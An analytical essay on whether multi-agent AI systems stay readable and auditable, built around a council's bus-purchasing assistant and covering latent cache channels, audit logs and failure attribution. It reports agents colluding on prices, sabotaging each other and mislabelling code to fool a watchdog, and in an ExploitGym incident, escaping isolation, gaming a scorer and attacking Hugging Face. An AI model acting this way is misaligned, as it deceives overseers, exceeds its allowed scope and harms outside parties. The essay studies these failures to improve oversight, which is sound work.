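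Easy actions are more worrying than easy questions. Submitting a quotation form or starting a process to watch an inbox doesn't take a long chain of reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore requires a model's text to contain the incriminating reasoning only when the harmful action needs reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the gravest harms to need it, but accept that some dangerous actions will not, especially as people routinely trust AI systems with more important tasks. For the council's inbox process, the record of tool calls would be a better source than anything the searcher wrote.

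The same reasoning partly answers Soares, who expects the difficult thinking to happen in a single component. The main agent has to weigh a lower price against a shorter winter range, and if that judgement is hard enough, it will need to write some of its reasoning down. Its chain of thought could then be the most informative text in the system. But this benefit comes from the difficulty of the work, so a monolithic agent would offer it too.

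### What a message leaves out

Subagents usually return their results without their reasoning, which may hide what influenced those results. In Young's figures, when a model followed a misleading hint, about two-thirds of the answers contained no word connected with the hint, although the reasoning usually did. Suppose the cost searcher relies on a confidential price list that it should not have opened. Its notes might mention the list, but the findings it sends to the main agent contain only the prices, so an official who reads only the hand-offs would see nothing wrong.

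*What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares several kinds of message, including the sender's full output with its reasoning, a brief summary, and the conclusion alone. Asking for short messages was not reliable, because a short message can still omit what the next agent needs. Agents that worked through dialogue needed more turns and used about three times as many tokens when they passed on only the finished work. A message can also keep the right topic but understate how strict a requirement is. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that binding requirements turned into caveats.

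Some messages are false. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that agents often describe a task as complete without having carried it out. A hand-off message is a component's own account of its work, so an official should check any important claim in it against the record of its tool calls.

Passing on all the reasoning would make the messages fuller, but it would lose some of the benefit of separate contexts. If the checker reads the cost searcher's reasons for trusting a supplier, it may accept them too. It is better to store each component's reasoning where officials and monitoring software can read it, and to give other components only what their jobs require. The messages then have a narrower use than premise 2 suggests, which is to record what one component told another so that an official can compare it with the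 sender's reasoning and actions. A single agent's record has no such messages to compare unless its developer makes the agent write some.

### Channels that carry numbers instead of words

Components can communicate through a *latent channel*, a link that lets models exchange internal numerical states instead of words. Most research on such channels uses the *key-value cache*, a store of numbers that a language model builds up as it reads. For every word and every layer, the cache holds a "key", which helps the model find relevant earlier material, and a "value", which holds the material itself.

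Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models in this way. Both read the same question, and each builds its own cache. A small extra network, the *fuser*, then takes the receiver's cache at each layer and the matching layer of the sender's, converts the sender's numbers into a form the receiver can use, and combines the two. A learned gate determines which layers accept the addition. If *C* is the receiver's cache at one layer, *S* the sender's and *F* the fuser, the result is

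*C*′ = *C* + *F*(*C*, *S*)

The receiver writes its answer from *C*′ without the sender ever writing anything. Fu and colleagues left both models unchanged and trained only the fuser, to improve the receiver's next-word predictions. LatentMAS, a simpler system, uses copies of one model, so it can place the sender's cache in front of the receiver's without conversion.

One attraction of Cache-to-Cache is speed. In a test with two very small models, it took 445 milliseconds per question, while communication by text took 1,596, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing its message. Fu and colleagues also report accuracy about 3 to 5% higher than with text.

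The other attraction is that words discard information. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of the field, Liu (2026) calculates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has room for more than 40,000. That room may not all hold useful content, and a longer message carries more than one token does, but some information is still lost. For example, a searcher that is 60% confident and another that is 95% confident might both write "the range is adequate", and the main agent can't tell from the message which is more confident. Zhou and colleagues argue that small losses like this accumulate as agents exchange more messages.

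Agents can also use readable and unreadable channels at the same time. In *HyLaT* (2026), agents exchange both text and latent tokens. An analysis of the models' attention suggests that in the second round, each agent's latent tokens drew mainly on the other agent's latent tokens, and that the final text drew on both. An official who read all the text would therefore see only part of the exchange.

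### Whether receivers use what they receive

Adding a latent channel may improve a system even if the channel carries no meaning. The numbers sent through it might just shift the receiver into a more helpful state. Zhang and Emu's *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, an audit from July 2026, tests for this by swapping messages. The receiver gets no message, the message meant for its question, or a message that the same sender produced for a different question. If the wrong message helps as much as the right one, the benefit did not come from what the sender had worked out about the receiver's question.

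The audit applied this test to LatentMAS, using models with four and eight billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 is a harder, competition-level set. The effects in the table are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Problems and model | Total effect of the channel | Effect with another question's message | Added by the right message |
|---|---|---|---|
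| GSM8K, 4 billion | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8 billion | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the last row, most of the gain remained when the message was replaced with one from a different question. In the first row, a harmful effect and a helpful one nearly cancelled out in the total. Each test had only 40 to 100 questions, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The firmest conclusion is that a better score doesn't show what information a channel carries.

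*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), a larger audit published a month later, gave the sender four made-up facts linking names to code words, then asked the receiver which name went with a particular word. With the right cache from LatentMAS, an eight-billion-parameter receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache containing irrelevant facts, it scored about 24%, close to chance. When the cache came from another question, about 64% of its answers matched what that cache implied. The receiver was evidently using the cache's content, even when it was misleading.

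On ordinary benchmark questions that the receiver could attempt alone, swapping the caches made little or no difference. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. In tests of other systems on the made-up facts, KVComm transferred some of the content, but the released version of Cache-to-Cache transferred none that Cheng and colleagues could detect, perhaps because both models read the same text during its training. This casts doubt on the explanation for Cache-to-Cache's higher accuracy, though not on the accuracy itself.

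Receivers can sometimes use a message's content even when they don't need it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 72.6% to 80.8% with the right messages and fell to 46.8% with the wrong ones.

The council's searchers would be like the senders that were given made-up facts, because they read web pages that the main agent never sees. A latent channel between the searchers and the main agent would probably carry their findings in a form an official could not read. Swapping messages could show that the channel mattered, but not whether it carried a bus price or a supplier's instructions. Drexler's limits on passwords and tools would still apply.

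### What current systems use

Public evidence suggests that agents normally communicate in text. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing systems relied on natural language, and Anthropic's and Cognition's published accounts of their own systems describe written instructions and findings. The eighteen methods at the centre of Liu's survey, which covers work up to 15 July 2026, come from research papers. Many of them require access to the internal states of both models, so researchers usually build them on models with downloadable weights. A customer who can reach a frontier model only through a company's text interface can't use methods that need this access.

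A company could check whether its own system uses a latent channel, but laboratories don't publish their full designs, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that no deployed frontier system uses one. An outsider would also need to know what a company meant by sharing a cache. Liu distinguishes latent messages from the reuse of caches to save computing power. If five searchers start from the same instructions, a provider can process those instructions once and reuse the result. This moves internal states around, but the text behind them still exists and can be read.

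Messages could also become harder to read even if they remain ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues warn that as developers do more training that rewards only results, models may drift away from legible English. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from such rewards without a preliminary stage of training on human-style examples, mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read. Training several agents together could affect their messages in the same way. In older experiments, agents that learned to communicate from scratch developed signals suited to the task rather than to human readers. Reid and colleagues include communication that becomes unreadable to humans among the failures that motivate their report.

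Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to chains of thought, and that it already monitors them in some internal deployments. This is a stated aim rather than a permanent commitment. The company also promised to report monitorability for future frontier reasoning models for as long as this remains an important part of its safety strategy, and it added results for several older models, including o3 and GPT-5.4. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to train or release a model. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signatories, but they signed as individuals. These statements concern the reasoning of individual models more than the messages between them.

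A capable model might also deliberately hide its reasoning, although OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents frontier models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring.

### Requiring text, and what it costs

Defenders of the argument from legibility can reply that a developer can allow components to exchange only text, and a buyer can require this by contract. Liu, whose survey sets out the case for latent channels, still recommends natural language where people need to oversee a system or where agents belong to different organisations. This rule is also easier to enforce at a hand-off between components than inside a model. If every message passes through a program that accepts only text, components cannot send each other a cache through it.

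The rule would not ensure that the text is complete or true. It also would not stop a single component from reasoning internally without words, which some newer designs make easier. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to intervene in training to keep reasoning readable, or train another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. A translation helps only if the translator is reliable, and an overseer who can't read the original would have to test that indirectly.

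*Learning to Be Monitored* and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) develop ways to train models so that monitors can learn more from their text. But Korbak and colleagues warn that directly rewarding how the reasoning looks could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. A searcher that learns to write reassuring notes would be harder to oversee than one that writes untidy ones, so developers would need to test models trained for readability on kinds of misbehaviour that the training did not cover.

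Using text would delay the council only slightly. In the test with two very small models, text took about 1.15 seconds longer per exchange than Cache-to-Cache. At that rate, eight hand-offs would add about nine seconds to a ten-minute job. Larger models write longer messages more slowly, but the delay would still matter little to the council. Keeping the checker and searchers in separate contexts may be a bigger drawback, if anything like the four-point loss of accuracy from 2023 persists. In a system whose agents exchange 10,000 messages one after another, the same delay per message would add more than three hours, which would give its developer a strong reason to ask whether anyone was reading the messages.

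## Whether the whole can be reconstructed from its records

Suppose the council's developer requires text at every hand-off and stores each component's reasoning and tool calls. On the assistant's advice, the council buys eleven electric buses. The following January, several run out of charge before finishing their afternoon routes. The council wants to know how the assistant came to recommend them and which component to fix. It needs an audit to find out, and the audit can succeed only if the messages together show what the system did, which is the second half of premise 2.

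### What an audit needs from a record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and monitoring. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system complied with its rules and to assign responsibility if it didn't. This is possible only if the system is auditable, meaning that it produces, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence. Monitoring doesn't necessarily provide that evidence. For example, a monitor might stop the cost searcher from submitting a form but keep no record of having done so, which would protect the council at the time without helping it settle a later dispute with a supplier.

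A defensible audit, they argue, ends in a verdict with five parts, and each part needs its own evidence.

| Part of the verdict | The auditor's question | How the council's record could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What happened? | It shows that a searcher opened a page, but not what was on the page |
| Context | What led up to it? | It leaves out failed attempts |
| Compliance | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for an official's approval |
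| Responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | It names the searcher that sent a form, but not the component that asked for prices |
| Integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit it |

The check in the compliance row can fail in a way that logging more events doesn't fix. Suppose the council has a rule that an official must approve every form before it goes to a supplier. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether any form went out without one, however many other events the log holds. Nian and colleagues prove this for any rule that depends on a missing field. They call such a rule *undecidable* from the record and count that as a third possible result, alongside compliance and violation.

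They report that current tools often omit or barely record errors, retries, fallbacks (the method an agent turns to when its first one fails), approvals and hand-offs between agents, citing *AgentRx* (2026), a study that analysed 170 failed runs by hand. In their example, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions, but it doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without those entries, an auditor can't distinguish an ordinary run from one in which the agent found a way around the rule. A missing approval entry could mean either that no approval took place or that nobody recorded it.

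There is only indirect evidence of how common these gaps are. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. They reason that a system that doesn't check what its tools receive is unlikely to keep trustworthy records either. That is plausible, but the scan looked for security flaws rather than missing logs, and it used a tool that some of the same researchers had built. They examined no commercial systems, which may have internal records that outsiders can't see.

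### One wrong number

The council's audit eventually finds that the main agent had told the winter searcher to find out how far the preferred bus could travel in cold weather. The searcher located the manufacturer's test report, but the download failed twice, so it used a news article about the test instead. The article gave a range of 210 km at −10 °C. The searcher wrote in its working notes that the article didn't mention how the test bus had heated its cabin. By then the notes ran to several thousand words, and the searcher condensed them into one page of findings.

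| Record | What it contains about winter range |
|---|---|
| Test report, which no component opened | 210 km at −10 °C, with a diesel heater |
| The searcher's working record | Two failed downloads, the switch to a news article, and a doubt about the heating |
| Findings sent to the main agent | 210 km at −10 °C, with a link to the article |
| The checker's result | The article supports the figure |
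| Final report | The bus can cover every route, the longest being 180 km |

The council's buses heat their cabins from the battery and have a range of only 150 km. Yet every hand-off message was readable, and the claim about the article was true. An official who read all eight hand-offs would have found nothing wrong, because the doubt about the heating appeared only in the searcher's working record.

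A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), describes a scheme that sorts faulty hand-offs into four types: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. The missing heater is a data gap. If the main agent had taken the figure to be about a different model of bus, that would have been referential drift.

Subagents are used partly because they leave information out in this way. Anthropic describes search as compression, in which each subagent explores a lot of material and passes on only the most important parts. To limit what is lost, it suggests letting subagents save their full work in files and send the main agent a short reference, which avoids a "game of telephone". If the winter searcher had saved its notes this way, the auditor could have read them even if the main agent never did.

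The log should also record failed downloads. Without them, the searcher would appear to have chosen a news article over a test report for no reason. The developer might then add an instruction to prefer original sources, but that wouldn't help, because the searcher had tried to open the report and the download tool had failed.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its research system. Users complained that agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. Full tracing of the live system let them find the causes and fix them systematically. Running the same question again would have been a poor substitute, because the agents can take different paths even from identical prompts. Testing by people, rather than tracing, revealed that early versions favored web pages designed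 to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers, and the engineers added guidance on judging sources.

Anthropic's routine monitoring doesn't read the contents of conversations, to protect privacy, so it could show that downloads were failing unusually often but not that a searcher had left a sentence about heating out of its findings. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with laws that limit how much personal data organisations keep. They list redaction, encryption and restricted access as possible remedies, but don't establish which would leave enough detail for an audit.

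### What kinds of failure the traces contain

The most widely used classification of multi-agent failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They studied seven multi-agent frameworks and, with help from human experts, defined 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A language model then used these categories to label 1,642 traces.

| Group | Share of failures | A common example |
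|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | An agent repeats steps it has already completed (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | about 32% | An agent's action doesn't match its stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the result | about 24% | A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict (9.1%) |

These figures give each category's share of failures, not how often systems fail, and they depend on which frameworks the researchers chose. Many of the failures could also happen in a single agent, which can repeat its own steps or write one thing and do another. Another 12.4% of failures involved agents that were unaware of the conditions for finishing.

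Withheld information accounted for less than 1% of the failures, but a labeller can identify it only if the trace shows that an agent had the information. The low figure therefore may not mean that omissions like the council's missing heater are rare. If the winter searcher's notes had not survived, its findings would have looked complete.

### How well auditors can locate a mistake

Even with a good trace, someone has to find the mistake in it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

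A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases on average. A model that read the log one step at a time was better at finding the exact step, but still found it in only 14.2% of cases on average. No single method achieved both results. Accuracy fell as logs got longer.

Results have improved considerably since then. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) maps how steps influenced one another. The table gives their results on the same set of failures, split by whether a program or a person designed the failed system. The first row gives results for the plain step-by-step method with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

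| Method | Right agent, program-designed | Exact step, program-designed | Right agent, hand-designed | Exact step, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, Opus 5 | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| *FALAT* | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025 the step-by-step method found the exact step in 25.5% of the program-designed cases and 8.8% of the hand-designed ones, so better models account for much of the gain. Hand-designed systems are closer to what a council would buy, and the best methods still miss the exact step in about seven in ten of the hand-designed cases.

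*DeFA* (2026) reports tests in which step-by-step reading found the exact step in only 22 to 27% of cases but came within three steps of it in about 60%. A near miss can still help a good deal if a person makes the final judgement, because an official can then read seven steps of a trace instead of sixty.

These scores may be too high for some reasons and too low for others. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the labelled mistakes tend to occur at predictable positions. If most of them come early in a run, a method that always guesses an early step will score well without examining the run. The paper therefore reports how much a method improves on guessing by position.

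*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark some good answers wrong. It attributes much of the apparent weakness of language models at failure attribution to the benchmarks. The bus failure has several such explanations. The purchase would probably have been prevented if the main agent had asked how the test bus was heated, if the searcher had passed on its doubt, or if the checker had looked for the conditions of the test. The earliest-step rule places the fault in the main agent's instruction, although many people would blame the searcher, which noticed the problem but didn't report it.

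*Who&When Pro* avoids arguments about labels by creating failures with known causes. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, inserts an error, and keeps the result only if the run then fails. This produced 12,326 failed runs. The method is sound, but an inserted error may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes agents make on their own. Some runs also still have more than one acceptable answer.

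None of this settles whether a divided system is easier to audit than a single agent. The question of which agent made a mistake arises only in a divided system, but the answer helps the auditor. If the council knows that the winter searcher made the mistake, it can set aside most of the trace and repair one component. A single agent's trace isn't divided by component, so the auditor must find the faulty step directly, which in all of these tests was harder than identifying the responsible agent.

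### Behaviour that no single record shows

In the cases so far, the trace contained the cause of the failure. But components that each work as designed can still fail together, as the planner and cost searcher did when they kept requesting quotations. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that produced failures of this kind.

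In one experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand pricing game, a standard model of competition in which sellers set prices and buyers look for the cheapest. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, they should undercut one another until prices are close to cost. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned against a price war and offered "to coordinate who covers which niches". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

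An auditor with access to that channel could easily have found the agreement. The experimenters then removed all direct communication, and the agents still colluded, using a public board that listed prices to match each other's to the penny. Without messages to read, an auditor would have to compare all the sellers' prices with each other and with the wholesale cost. In any one seller's record, checking a competitor's price and matching it looks like normal business, unless the agent's reasoning shows that it is trying to keep prices high.

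In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. A single agent's log would show a program that kept trying to get its job accepted. Such a program is reasonable if only one agent runs it, but the system became congested because they all did. This failure is easier to audit than the price matching because the requests can be counted at the queue. But that requires a record kept at the queue, which a developer who logs only what each agent does will not have.

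Anthropic says such failures happen partly because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice when they face the same situation. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In a case like this, an auditor would need to look for what the agents had in common rather than which one was responsible, because replacing any one of them with another copy would change nothing.

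Important information can also stay scattered across separate records. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36% of the time. An auditor who gathered the four records could see afterwards which facts had never come up or had failed to persuade anyone. A single agent with all the facts avoided the problem and chose correctly nearly every time.

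In one experiment, agents created false evidence that could mislead an auditor. Three instances of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other's work by disabling accounts, writing scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planting harmful code disguised as another agent's. One agent running Opus 4.6 planned to label its program as a rival's so that the rival's watchdog would leave it alone. An auditor who trusted the labels in the system's logs would have blamed the wrong agent.

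Anthropic found out because the agents had written down what they were doing, which is a point in favour of readable reasoning. The outcome depended heavily on the model, since 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic ran all of these artificial experiments on its own models, and it expects agents in real use to behave less alike because they will have different histories. The experiments are good evidence that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often they do.

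### Repairing the record

Defenders of the argument from legibility can accept most of this and reply that bad records are an engineering problem. Developers can add the missing fields, protect the log and agree on standards. They can't do the same for the inside of a neural network, because saving every number a model computes doesn't produce a record that an auditor can read. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current techniques for explaining models, developed mainly for models that make one prediction at a time, have serious limitations when applied to systems that plan and act over many steps.

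Reasonable evidence supports the first half of this reply. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools. It checks each tool call before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It records the full request, the result and the decision. Each entry carries a digital signature and a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry later breaks the chain of codes. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, or about a third of a second for a searcher that makes forty calls. In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

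Aegis would have recorded the winter searcher's failed downloads if each attempt went through it as a tool call. It is less useful for establishing responsibility, because it records which component made a call but not the full chain of delegation that led to it. Nian and colleagues also tested each of their proposals separately, using tools they had helped to build, and have not yet fully audited a working system.

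Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that developers designed today's logs for debugging, so the logs don't establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came or whether any are missing. To make responsibility traceable, every sender in their system must sign its messages and cite the earlier ones it acted on. The main agent's recommendation would have to cite the winter searcher's finding, so an auditor could follow the citations back instead of guessing what the recommendation depended on.

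Audita also replaces the search for a single culprit with a degree of responsibility:

*ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

*X* is a smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome, and *W* is any set of other messages that the calculation has to hold fixed. If only the winter searcher reported the 210 km range, and a correct figure would have prevented the purchase, *X* has one message, *W* is empty and the searcher's degree is 1. If the cost searcher had reported the same figure, and either message alone would have persuaded the main agent, correcting just one would not have prevented the purchase, so *X* contains both messages and each searcher's degree is ½. The method can also count a message an agent failed to send, but only if the developer specified in advance that the agent had a duty to send it. To hold the searcher responsible for leaving out the heating,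 the council's developer would need a rule that searchers must report the conditions of any test they cite.

Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as a model acting as judge when tested on groups of models solving school mathematics problems. In simulated industrial accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the judge models always assigned it to someone. But Audita's exact results require rerunning the system under identical conditions, which customers who access a model over the internet usually can't do. Without such reruns, Audita can provide only statistical support.

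The guarantees also assume that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. The sellers that matched prices through a public board would violate this assumption unless the board was part of the record. Agents that communicated through a shared folder, or by changing a program that another agent used, would also violate it. Better message logs can't solve this, so the developer has to identify the parts of the environment through which agents can affect one another and record those too.

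Sometimes the record of which component wrote a passage is lost, for example when an official pastes part of the assistant's report into an email without its labels. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it attributed only 21 to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The technique can't recover the record of a failed download or an approval, because those events were never in the text.

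Records become harder to combine when the agents belong to different organisations. If a bus supplier's agent answered the cost searcher's questions, the supplier would keep that agent's trace to itself. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures in such arrangements with those in Cemri and colleagues' classification, which drew on systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Some kinds of failure were missing from that classification because they arise only when agents act for different people or hold private information. Nian and colleagues leave open how several parties, each with part of the trace, could reach a joint verdict without anyone seeing all of it.

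Tools for reading records are improving along with tools for keeping them. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, which gives a model a closed environment where it can run code, repeat tests and examine error logs while it investigates a failure. Its best version reached near-human agreement, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the council's case, such an investigator could retry the download and discover that the tool was broken. Weaker models were biased towards blaming the task and constructing plausible defences of the agent, so a council that used one as its auditor might receive a convincing explanation of why nothing was wrong with the assistant.

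The second half of the defenders' reply, about the inside of a network, is true but supports their case less than it seems to, because every component of a divided system, including the main agent that weighs range against price, is also a network with unreadable internals. A program like Aegis can also record a single agent's tool calls just as well as a searcher's. If the council improves its records, it should compare its system with a single agent whose records are equally good.

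The remaining difference is in what each component received. The council's records show that the searcher's doubt about the heating never reached the main agent, because the message didn't contain it, so the council knows it has to change what searchers report. If a single agent had done all the work, the same doubt would have been somewhere in its context when it recommended the buses. The trace might not show whether the agent had considered the doubt and dismissed it or had lost track of it, and those two faults need different repairs.

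## Whether inspection can keep pace with the number of agents

The council's assistant passes eight messages for each question. At 300 words a message and 240 words a minute, an official would need ten minutes to read them, about as long as the assistant takes to do the work. With so few messages, the council can satisfy premise 3 of the argument from legibility, that someone reads the messages in time, by assigning somebody to read them. The premise becomes much harder to satisfy as the number of agents grows.

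### How much there is to read

Suppose an orchestrator starts five subagents, each of them starts five more, and this continues until there are four layers below the orchestrator. The number of agents is then

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

Every agent except the orchestrator has a link to the agent that started it, so there are 780 links. If ten messages of 300 words cross each link, the total is 2.34 million words. One person would need about 162 hours, or four working weeks, to read them. A fifth layer would raise that to more than 800 hours. These figures leave out the agents' reasoning and tool calls.

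A single agent that did the same amount of work would also leave a very long trace, so the volume alone doesn't count against dividing the work. Dividing it even gives an official a shortcut, which is to start with the orchestrator's own five links. These carry 15,000 words, about an hour's reading, but they cover only what the top layer of subagents reported. Suppose every agent has an 80% chance of passing on a warning it should report. A warning from the bottom layer must cross four links, so it would reach the orchestrator only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ = 0.41). In the council's much smaller system, the winter searcher's doubt about the heating disappeared at the first link.

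### What a random sample can find

An official who can't read everything could read some of the messages at random. If the official reads a fraction *s* of them, and a problem appears in *k* of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

For the system of 781 agents, a 2% sample is 156 messages, or a little over three hours of reading.

| Messages that show the problem | Chance that a 2% sample includes one | Reading needed for a 95% chance |
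|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 154 hours |
| 5 | 10% | 73 hours |
| 50 | 64% | 9 hours |

The formula assumes that the official picks each message independently and with the same probability, that each of the *k* messages reveals the problem on its own, and that the official always recognises it. If the official recognises only half of the revealing messages, the 64% in the last row drops to about 40%. If the official picks whole agents instead of single messages, and one agent wrote all fifty, the chance is 2%. When the council's assistant recommended the wrong buses, no message mentioned the diesel heater, so *k* was zero and reading every message would not have revealed the problem.

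Sampling therefore works well for finding problems that recur, but it often misses a problem that happens only once. This is a risk with subagents, because the only sign of a forgotten inbox process might be one line in one message.

### Agents that found one another

In July 2026 a somewhat larger group formed at OpenAI without anyone designing it. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered that they could leave notes for each other there.

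In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

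The trouble began with tasks that agents could not complete. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

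One agent with a large budget also became something like an orchestrator. It took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, then began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even very long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

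OpenAI had given each of these agents a whole task, so they were not a decomposed system in the usual sense. The incident is still relevant to the council because it shows that agents can create hand-offs that aren't in any diagram. An official who read only the messages sent over links the developer designed would have missed these.

### How readable the messages were

Most messages were English words joined by underscores, mixed with abbreviations and the names that agents had given themselves. The first one on the main board asked for help and ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that nothing in the program used the flawed code's output and that the agent wanted suggestions. Wijk and colleagues thought such a message would be hard to understand without more context, yet other agents often seemed to understand similar ones at once. The agents may have already shared the context, since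 they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

Human investigators had more trouble. They mistook "PHASEONE", part of the coordinating agent's name, for a stage in one of the group's projects, and discovered the error only on their third visit to OpenAI. The agents had also split nearly 6,000 files into about a million fragments. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but inspected far fewer.

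The agents' private reasoning was much plainer. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and then explained why they would join anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They often wrote about getting past automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about avoiding detection by people. This is good evidence for premise 2, at least for messages and reasoning combined, because a person who opened the right transcript could have learned what the agent was doing and why.

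Finding the right transcript was harder. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If they averaged 20 words, one person could read them all in about 88 hours. But the investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if these averaged only one million tokens, one person reading full-time would need more than thirty years to read them all.

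Nobody had to read the whole board to notice that something was wrong. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of its messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face. A random sample of ten items from that afternoon would almost certainly have included at least one about the attack (1 − 0.4¹⁰ = 99.99%). A reader might not have understood every abbreviation, but the agents mentioned Hugging Face often enough to make the subject clear. The number of agents made the incident very hard to reconstruct afterwards, but not hard to detect.

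### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's account of the incident describes several occasions when staff or security tools detected the agents' activity. The May and June messages were on earlier boards, which the company wiped in early July without knowing how important they were.

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | How OpenAI interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission | It did not lead to a wider response |
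| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
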